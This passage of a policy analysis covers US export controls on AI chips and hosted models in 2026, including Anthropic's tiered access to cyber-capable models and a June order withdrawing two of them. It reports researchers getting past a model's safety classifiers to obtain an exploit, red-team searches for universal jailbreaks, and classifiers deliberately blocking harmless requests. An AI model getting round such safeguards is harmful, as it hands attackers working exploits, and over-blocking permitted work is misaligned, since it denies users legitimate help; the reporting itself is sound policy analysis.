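- The Emirati AI company G42 and a related company, Core42.
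- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

MGX, another Emirati company, still needs licences, but BIS intends to review applications involving it favourably. Other companies can ask to join the list. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) warns that the practical benefits for some commercial companies may be smaller than the headlines suggested. BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, although one application can cover thousands of chips.

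The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies. BIS does not explain in the rule what that would involve. Moving their headquarters would presumably bring them more firmly under American law, but the UAE would then have partly lost its national champion after investing and breaking with Huawei. If the companies stay Emirati, they can apply again through the ordinary approval process, so the deadline works as a review date that also puts strong pressure on them to become American.

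The United States can enforce its conditions by letting an approval lapse or removing a name from the list, and its bans on supplying certain Chinese and military users apply even to approved buyers. The UAE has no comparable way to enforce US commitments. The July rule does not make chip access depend on the $1.4 trillion pledge, or even mention it, so the UAE could slow its investments if Washington slowed chip exports. This gives the UAE real leverage, but only through political bargaining.

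The 2025 authorisation also covered Saudi Arabia, but the July rule covers only the UAE, so Saudi buyers presumably still need a licence for each purchase.

### Deals compared with published tiers

The Emirati deal shows why a government might prefer negotiation to fixed tiers. The diffusion rule put the UAE in the same tier as about 120 other countries, although few of them could finance enormous data centres or handle as much trade bound for other countries. In a deal, BIS could approve a handful of companies, exclude unknown ones and give two important recipients a deadline. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities. A single quota for every country could not have made these distinctions, although the diffusion rule's system of approved companies could have made some of them.

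Country-by-country deals are less predictable than the diffusion rule was. Under that rule, a company in Malaysia could look up its country's quota and the requirements for exceeding it. Under the present system, it could buy freely until 19 November 2026 and then needed a licence, with a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way. Malaysia's government cannot look up what it would have to offer to get an arrangement like the UAE's. The November rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But a published rule may not last either, as the fate of the diffusion rule showed.

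Deals also get less scrutiny. BIS issued the UAE rule without asking for public comments and made it effective four days before its formal publication. This was legal because the law exempts export control rules from the usual consultation. The diffusion rule had skipped the same step, but BIS gave companies four months to comply with it and invited comments in the meantime. The terms of the Emirati investment pledge did not go through even that limited process.

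New applicants in the UAE get an answer within 30 days from the Commerce Secretary, who consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Companies will like the speed. But the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. They are the departments most likely to object on military grounds, so the process may be faster partly because the security review is weaker.

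Deals probably work best for a few rich partners with a lot at stake. A poorer country cannot offer $1.4 trillion, and a system of deals gives it no published standard to meet instead.

### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's second instrument, the American AI Exports Program, is aimed at a wider group of buyers. It results from an executive order, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. A "stack" here means all the layers a working AI system needs. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, launched the program's main phase on 16 March 2026, three days after BIS's draft on chip purchases disappeared.

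It invited groups of American companies to propose packages during a 90-day window starting on 1 April. As Fudan University describes it, a full package contains:

- computers designed for AI
- data centre storage
- AI models
- cybersecurity measures
- applications for particular sectors.

A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and keep a standing offer for foreign buyers. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one opportunity and supplies only the layers the deal requires, so smaller companies can take part. The Commerce Secretary chooses the consortia after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

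Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system for its hospitals. Without the programme, it might buy Nvidia chips from one company, rent storage from another and download a free Chinese model. A pre-set consortium would offer the ministry chips, storage, an American model, security and hospital software together, with the US government's endorsement. The package would tie the hardware to an American model, which selling chips alone does not do.

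In return, the buyer pays and accepts a system whose parts come from suppliers that Washington has chosen. This simplifies purchasing, especially for a ministry with few engineers, but may make it harder to replace one part later. The main obligations would presumably be in commercial contracts between the buyer and the consortium. The two governments would not need a treaty, and the buyer would not owe Washington a Gulf-style investment.

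The programme's outline does not suggest that a package comes with an export licence. A consortium selling chips to a Brazilian ministry would presumably still have to apply to BIS under the November rule, even though another part of the Commerce Department had selected the consortium. If BIS refused the licence or took months to decide, being selected would do little to help the consortium make the sale.

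The window for proposals closed around the end of June. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has approved any packages since then. Until it does, the programme mostly shows what the administration wants to sell.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative, led by Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs Jacob Helberg, to secure the supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. Diplomats signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. The Atlantic Council's early assessment, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), counts eleven signatory states. The day before the signing, Japan welcomed the initiative in a joint statement with the United States, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

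Governments that join accept the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement of shared commitments to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. In return, they get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework encourages them to coordinate export controls, but it is not binding.

Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. At its second summit, in June 2026, it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean and Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, both report that a larger group of 35 signed a statement on AI there. That statement was looser still, committing its signatories to little more than a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

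Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, joined Pax Silica in June and then signed up to China's rival framework. It is the only country known to belong to both. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not take part in both camps and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the incentive as access to the members' investment opportunities and the threat as exclusion from them. The draft was undated and did not name China, and it may have changed since or never been sent.

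The draft describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment, but some of the 35 governments had apparently signed only the looser AI statement, so Washington would be holding them to a promise they had not made. A country that values Chinese technology or trade also may not mind losing access to investments of unproven value.

In November, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, and one aim is to prevent the unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Radar Digital's *U.S.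 and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that five working groups will coordinate the effort and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The working groups could turn general promises into practical measures, such as matching export controls or shared information about smugglers. But fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed, and no EU country did. A commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the group of building an "exclusive small circle".

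Singapore's case shows that coalition membership has little effect on licensing. Singapore signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology at almost the same time as BIS listed it among five countries with an unacceptable risk of leaks. Both decisions may be justified, since a trading hub with a diversion problem is a useful partner in solving it. Still, the signature does not help Singaporean companies get chips, while Polish companies need no licence whether or not their government signs.

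### Who depends on whom

The main complaints about Pax Silica, according to Bean, are that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He had written a sceptical article himself, *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, but he still considers the group the best placed of its kind. The lack of binding terms probably explains some of its growth, since two dozen governments would not have ratified a treaty on chips and minerals in six months.

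The lack of binding terms also hurts Washington less than its partners, because American export rules are binding. In the November rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A partner that breaks its Pax Silica promises may therefore face consequences under American law, but it can only complain if the United States breaks its own.

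Fudan University sees the approach as a way for the United States to design the chips, set the rules and collect the profits while everyone else depends on its permission. Helberg used similar language about America's rivals in a talk at the Hudson Institute, saying that they were turning supply chains into tools of coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". Partner governments might reasonably ask what would stop Washington from doing the same. They signed the June statement on AI while an American order was keeping two of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide.

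The defence is that the United States and its partners depend on each other. The declaration calls a reliable supply chain indispensable to "our mutual economic security", and the United States does need supplies from its partners. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, Japan supplies essential materials for making the chips, and Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States would rather not buy from China. If each member controls something the others need, none can cut off a partner without risking retaliation.

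This argument is fair for South Korea and Japan, though their leverage is slow to use and using it would hurt them too. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, American chip production would suffer, but so would two of South Korea's largest companies. The United States can shut off a hosted model the same day, with much less harm to itself.

The argument is weaker for members whose contributions are easier to replace. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Philippines' proposed contribution includes land for a technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, and that tens of thousands of people have protested against it. Investors can build data centres in many countries, so the Philippines would gain little power over the United States by hosting them. It would mostly gain jobs and investment, and would have to decide whether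 those were worth the land.

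## Hosted models: who gets which version, and when

Most users outside the United States access advanced American AI through an account on a model that an American company hosts. The company decides what each account can do. It can give different users versions of the same system with more or fewer capabilities enabled, a practice called capability tiering, without sending the model's weights anywhere.

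### One request on several kinds of account

Suppose a security engineer at a bank in Lyon suspects a flaw in the bank's login page. If she asks Anthropic's most capable model to find the flaw and write a working attack to prove it is real, the answer depends on her account.

A user with an ordinary account gets Fable. Before Fable replies, separate AI systems called classifiers check whether the request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user about the switch. More than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch, and in those Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

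Mythos is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. To use it for security work, the engineer or her bank must apply to a scheme that has had three levels of access since October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, Defense Access would let her confirm that the flaw is real, but she would need Red Team Access to develop the attack. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and the networks banks use to pay each other. The biology safeguards stay on at all three levels. Biomedical researchers apply through a separate programme. Anthropic's plan in June was to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards in that programme and keep the cyber ones on.

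The bank could also get much of the benefit without direct access to Mythos. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to use it to scan their code through an application called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot type instructions to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. This is a sensible way to reach customers whom the company has not vetted, but it depends on customers scanning their own code, because a list of serious flaws in somebody else's software would also help an attacker.

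Anthropic also limits the use of Fable and Mythos on two of its individual plans, Max and Ultra. Subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on these models before they have to pay extra or switch. An organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25.

### From 50 partners to an application form

At first Anthropic sorted users much more crudely. On 7 April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to its launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

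When it extended the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, Anthropic looked for ones whose code would cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times got a list of countries from an unnamed source, which Durán, in *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, passes on:

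- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance
- France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland
- India, Japan and South Korea.

The source also named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Anthropic later confirmed that Australian organisations were taking part, as iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports.

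All of these 15 countries except India and Switzerland were in the allied tier of the 2025 diffusion rule. India's inclusion makes sense if Anthropic was considering how many people an attack could hurt. The list has no Gulf state, although the United Arab Emirates had by then negotiated access to tens of thousands of advanced chips. The list may be incomplete, and a country's place on it means only that at least one organisation there got access.

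In October Anthropic replaced the invitations with applications. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that the model finds many flaws.

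### Who chose the partners

Anthropic picked the partners, but the US government had a say well before it had published any rule on the subject. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had opposed, on security grounds, an earlier plan to add about 70 organisations. Within weeks Anthropic announced twice as many. It said it had worked closely with the government on the expansion, but neither has publicly explained what changed.

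Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in collaboration with the US government." It sets no target time for these reviews, but aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. Anthropic has said that existing Glasswing members will move into the Specialized tier, so a Japanese or German member presumably needs the US government's continued consent. A foreign company that applies for Defense Access faces no government review, as far as Anthropic's guide shows.

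### The EU's request

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked about Mythos soon after the launch. TeckNexus reports that Anthropic told the Commission to get permission from the US administration first. At the time, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States with access, and some British financial institutions got access later. TNW, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic and the Commission met four or five times before talks stalled.

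Relations got worse in May. Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and that the Commission would use them to get access if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of the month, Commission officials flew to San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that by 1 June Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing.

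ENISA still could not use the model. The two sides had to agree on "secure access" (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*), and they were also discussing how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European bodies used the model (Heise, *Anthropic opens Mythos*). The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). By then Anthropic had released version 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Neither side has said which safeguards are on in ENISA's version (TNW, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

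The EU therefore waited five months from the launch and three from the offer. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have equally capable models within six to twelve months, so the talks over terms took up half of the shorter, six-month estimate. The US order suspending both models caused 18 days of the delay. Negotiation probably caused most of the rest, and at least some of the open questions were about protecting Europe's own systems.

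CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, objects that the EU spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. It wants the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive abilities itself. That would help with open-weight models, but to test a closed model like Mythos, even an excellent European laboratory would need the developer to give it access, or the legal power to require access.

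### How OpenAI's programmes compare

OpenAI has a similar system. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Its vetting programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's, considers the two alike. A second OpenAI initiative, Daybreak, is closer in purpose to Glasswing, since it aims to find software flaws and produce patches. Through Daybreak, OpenAI gave a limited group access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model reportedly about as capable as Mythos.

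The companies differ more in how they treated Europe. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in May, while Anthropic was still refusing. ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5, and then received OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI is no more independent of Washington than Anthropic is. As Chicago Policy Review points out, on 26 June it limited the early release of GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request.

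Anthropic and OpenAI now affect who can compete in the security business by deciding who gets access to their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to models. Escape, a security company, announced on consecutive days that it had been admitted to OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's. A rival that both companies turned down would have to work with weaker tools and could not easily find a third supplier of the same quality.

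### Who abroad can use the restricted models in December 2026

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as available to all users and Mythos as available to organisations that apply through the cyber or life sciences programme. For security work, a foreign user has these options:

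| Access | What the user gets | Open to foreigners? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The full model, except where safeguards step in | Yes, wherever Anthropic sells it |
| Claude Security | A list of flaws and suggested fixes from Mythos | Yes, on an Enterprise plan |
| Mythos, Defense Access | Defensive work, including confirming flaws | Apparently, for organisations and individuals |
| Mythos, Red Team Access | Simulated attacks and attack tools | Apparently, for organisations only |
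| Mythos, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Yes, if Anthropic approves after a joint review with the US government |
| Mythos in AWS GovCloud | Defensive work on US government systems | No |

Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program does not list eligible countries, but Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity, which suggests that foreigners can apply. At least one has been approved. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how the safeguards on Opus 5.5 interrupted Sebastian van de Meer, a German system administrator, at work on 26 September. He applied and was approved the same day. His case shows that a German could pass the vetting, but not that every nationality can, and the programme did not yet include Mythos.

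The GovCloud version is the only one with an explicit national restriction. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to US public-sector security teams through GovCloud, a separate set of Amazon data centres run by US citizens. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), customers there can use Mythos with data subject to ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. An allied defence ministry might well want an equivalent, but Anthropic has not announced one.

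### Every extra user needs chips

Limited computing power would restrict access to the best models even if nobody worried about misuse. Serving another customer costs almost nothing with ordinary software, but a hosted AI model uses expensive chips whenever it answers, so a provider that is short of chips can serve a new customer only by giving someone else less. For this reason, Leicht, in *Cut Off*, calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game, and notes that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it sought data centre space from its rival xAI.

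Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 reflect the shortage of capacity. The company included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. From the next day, it planned to charge subscribers for each use until it had enough capacity to restore the model to subscriptions. Foreigners and Americans faced the same limit. But a company that has to ration access can easily start ranking its customers, and Leicht expects Washington to take an interest in who comes first. He recalls a proposal in Congress to give American buyers first refusal on American chips, and suggests that American companies could one day get the same priority for the output of models.

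He also argues that technical progress will not solve the problem. Efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap, but a company in competition with others, or a defender facing well-equipped attackers, needs this year's. Leicht predicted that the successor to Mythos would cost more than Mythos did. So far he has been wrong about the price, which providers set per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

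| Model | Reading a million tokens | Writing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

A security team that fed in a billion tokens of code and got back 100 million tokens of analysis would have paid $37,500 at the first price and $12,000 at the last. The price fell by 68 percent in seven months while the model got better. This does not refute Leicht's wider point, because a provider can cut its prices and still run out of chips, and customers tend to use more when prices fall. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing reached about 200 organisations.

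### Export-grade AI

Chicago Policy Review expects these practices to develop into "export-grade intelligence", in which the version a customer gets depends on its country. Its precedent is the arms trade, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons and sold allies very capable but more controlled alternatives. AI would allow finer control, because a provider can keep changing what a hosted model does for each customer, while a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery. Close allies would then bargain for better versions, shorter delays and promises that their access won't be suddenly withdrawn, and other countries would get weaker models under closer monitoring.

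Foreign organisations have already received models later than American ones, or received older versions. The first Glasswing partners were mostly American. When Washington began to relax the June order, it cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 only to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). ENISA started with a version that was already out of date. Such delays and older versions put foreign organisations at a disadvantage, because attackers may soon have similar models.

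But in December 2026, Anthropic sorts users mainly by what they do and whether it can check who they are, rather than by nationality. Unverified start-ups in Ohio and Brazil both get Fable, while a vetted penetration tester in Munich can probably use a version of Mythos that most Americans cannot. Anthropic could rank access by nationality with little technical work, because its system already attaches permissions to individual accounts, but so far the US government has demanded this only briefly.

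The export version also can't be too weak. Chicago Policy Review concedes that American leverage lasts only while American models are clearly better than the alternatives and the terms are tolerable. If the export version fell behind the best Chinese open-weight model, foreign customers would have little reason to accept the monitoring.

### Whether restriction hurts defenders more than attackers

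Another objection to vetted access, at home or abroad, is that it may leave everyone less safe if it holds up thousands of defenders to stop a few attackers. Most people who ask a model about software flaws want to fix them. Glasswing's results support this objection. The 129,000 flaws average about 645 per partner even if all 200 or so partners contributed, and organisations outside the programme presumably had many similar flaws they did not know about. Anthropic admits that its public models block most cyber work, including some harmless requests. The danger may also have been smaller than it first looked, as a June Reuters report by Foo described early fears that Mythos would enable attacks as apparently overstated.

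The best reply is that the restrictions seem to stop people. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks without trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept it from making any progress. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat the safeguards in every case, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An attacker limited to Fable would therefore have lost a good deal, at least until rivals caught up. The quiet months since April are weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers did not have Mythos then.

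Wider access would also help defenders less than the number of flaws suggests, because patching is already the bottleneck and small utilities lack the staff to use the model. The case against restriction is much stronger for professional testers and independent researchers, who have to write realistic attacks to do their jobs. Anthropic's October tiers are meant to serve both groups, but individuals can get only Defense Access. A freelance researcher who needs to build an exploit must first find an organisation to apply for her, whether she works in Nairobi or New York.

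## Withdrawing access: the June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

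### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before that deadline. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had still given the government a preview of the model.

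Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours.

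On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company. The Commerce Department had used such letters before, including to restrict some of Nvidia's sales to China. This one required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and left its older models running.

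| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

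### Why Anthropic shut out Americans too

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider usually knows a customer's email address and payment details, and can estimate the customer's location from the internet connection, but none of these shows citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago, for example, looks like an American customer. Even checking passports might not have been enough, because US export law generally does not treat permanent residents as foreign.

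Many people also use a model without an account with its developer. Companies build Fable into their own products through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. If an American company sells a customer service tool that works this way, Anthropic sees requests from one American account and cannot tell who typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the same problem affects companies' internal tools and agents that send requests on their own. A foreign employee or contractor could use the model indirectly without knowing it.

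Legion LegalTech, for example, is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. If Anthropic had blocked only accounts registered abroad, those developers could have kept using the model through the company's American account, in breach of the order.

Given a few weeks, Anthropic could probably have set up a service for a limited number of verified Americans. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, and it accepts passports from applicants to its cyber programme. It could now apply a similar order more selectively to those applicants, but doing the same for hundreds of millions of ordinary users, and for the customers of every company that uses the API, would still be very difficult.

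The order also treated all foreigners alike. The diffusion rule had at least distinguished Britain from Russia, but the order put the UK's AI Security Institute under the same licence requirement as a Russian intelligence officer. The institute was testing the models when it lost access.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration has not publicly explained its decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

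Still, there was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept that ability from Fable's users, and Amazon's researchers had got past some of them within three days of Fable's release. If a foreign intelligence service had used the same method to collect working attacks, nobody could have taken them back. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence. An official who had just heard Amazon's account might well have wanted to switch the model off before investigating.

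Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping foreigners from using Fable would not have denied China the ability.

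Anthropic also argued that officials had misunderstood what the bypass meant. It deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore only get help with harmless tasks, such as routine debugging. Anthropic said this was the case with Amazon's technique, and it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

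Finally, Anthropic objected to the precedent. It argued that every model probably has some bypass, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop almost all new releases. The company does not oppose government power to block unsafe models, but it wants Congress to create a transparent process for doing so, based on technical evidence.

Anthropic's tests are persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report, but Anthropic ran them itself, and they don't show how far a more determined attacker could have taken the same technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, also examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the danger was smaller than the government feared. Rasser objects that no trusted process existed for finding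 this out before the shutdown, and that it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims.

The scope of the order is harder to defend than its speed. Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted partners, and Anthropic had already lifted some of the model's safeguards for them, so a bypass of Fable's safeguards was a weak reason to cut them off. And if Anthropic had managed to exclude only foreigners, American criminals could have kept using the bypass.

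Some people saw a political motive behind the order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had insulted its chief executive on social media. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but his criticism of the process does not depend on it. The quick reversal is evidence against a political motive, since a government that wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to restore access to the models within three weeks.

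### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so officials no longer considered each user's nationality within those organisations. A Canadian working for an approved American company, for example, could use the model. Access therefore returned first for the model with fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

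Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos while the company and the government discussed wider access.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the model that Fable's users got back was slightly less useful, even though Anthropic considered the bypass harmless.

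Anthropic also announced four commitments to the US government:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
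- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It is unclear whether Commerce demanded any of this in return for lifting the order. Anthropic says the list combines new proposals with work it was already doing, which included nearly two years of cooperation on pre-release testing. All four commitments are to the US government, and foreign users, who had lost access because they were foreign, got no promise of notice or consultation before another shutdown.

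Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score bypasses. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, although it may have scored higher on ease of use because it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix it. A shared scale could help officials decide when a discovery justifies an emergency order. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so they have an interest in setting a high threshold for government action.

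### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers in the June letter, according to Mayer Brown. The first, under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

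Commerce could use these powers on a hosted model only by treating the model as a controllable item and its use from abroad as an export. Mayer Brown considers both claims new. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, but Commerce had never treated a model as controlled technology separately from its weights or source code. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

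The claim about exports conflicted with BIS's guidance. When a user in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. Under three advisory opinions on cloud computing that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, using software remotely was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. An advisory opinion does not bind the government as firmly as a statute does, but a company would expect some warning before BIS abandoned three of them.

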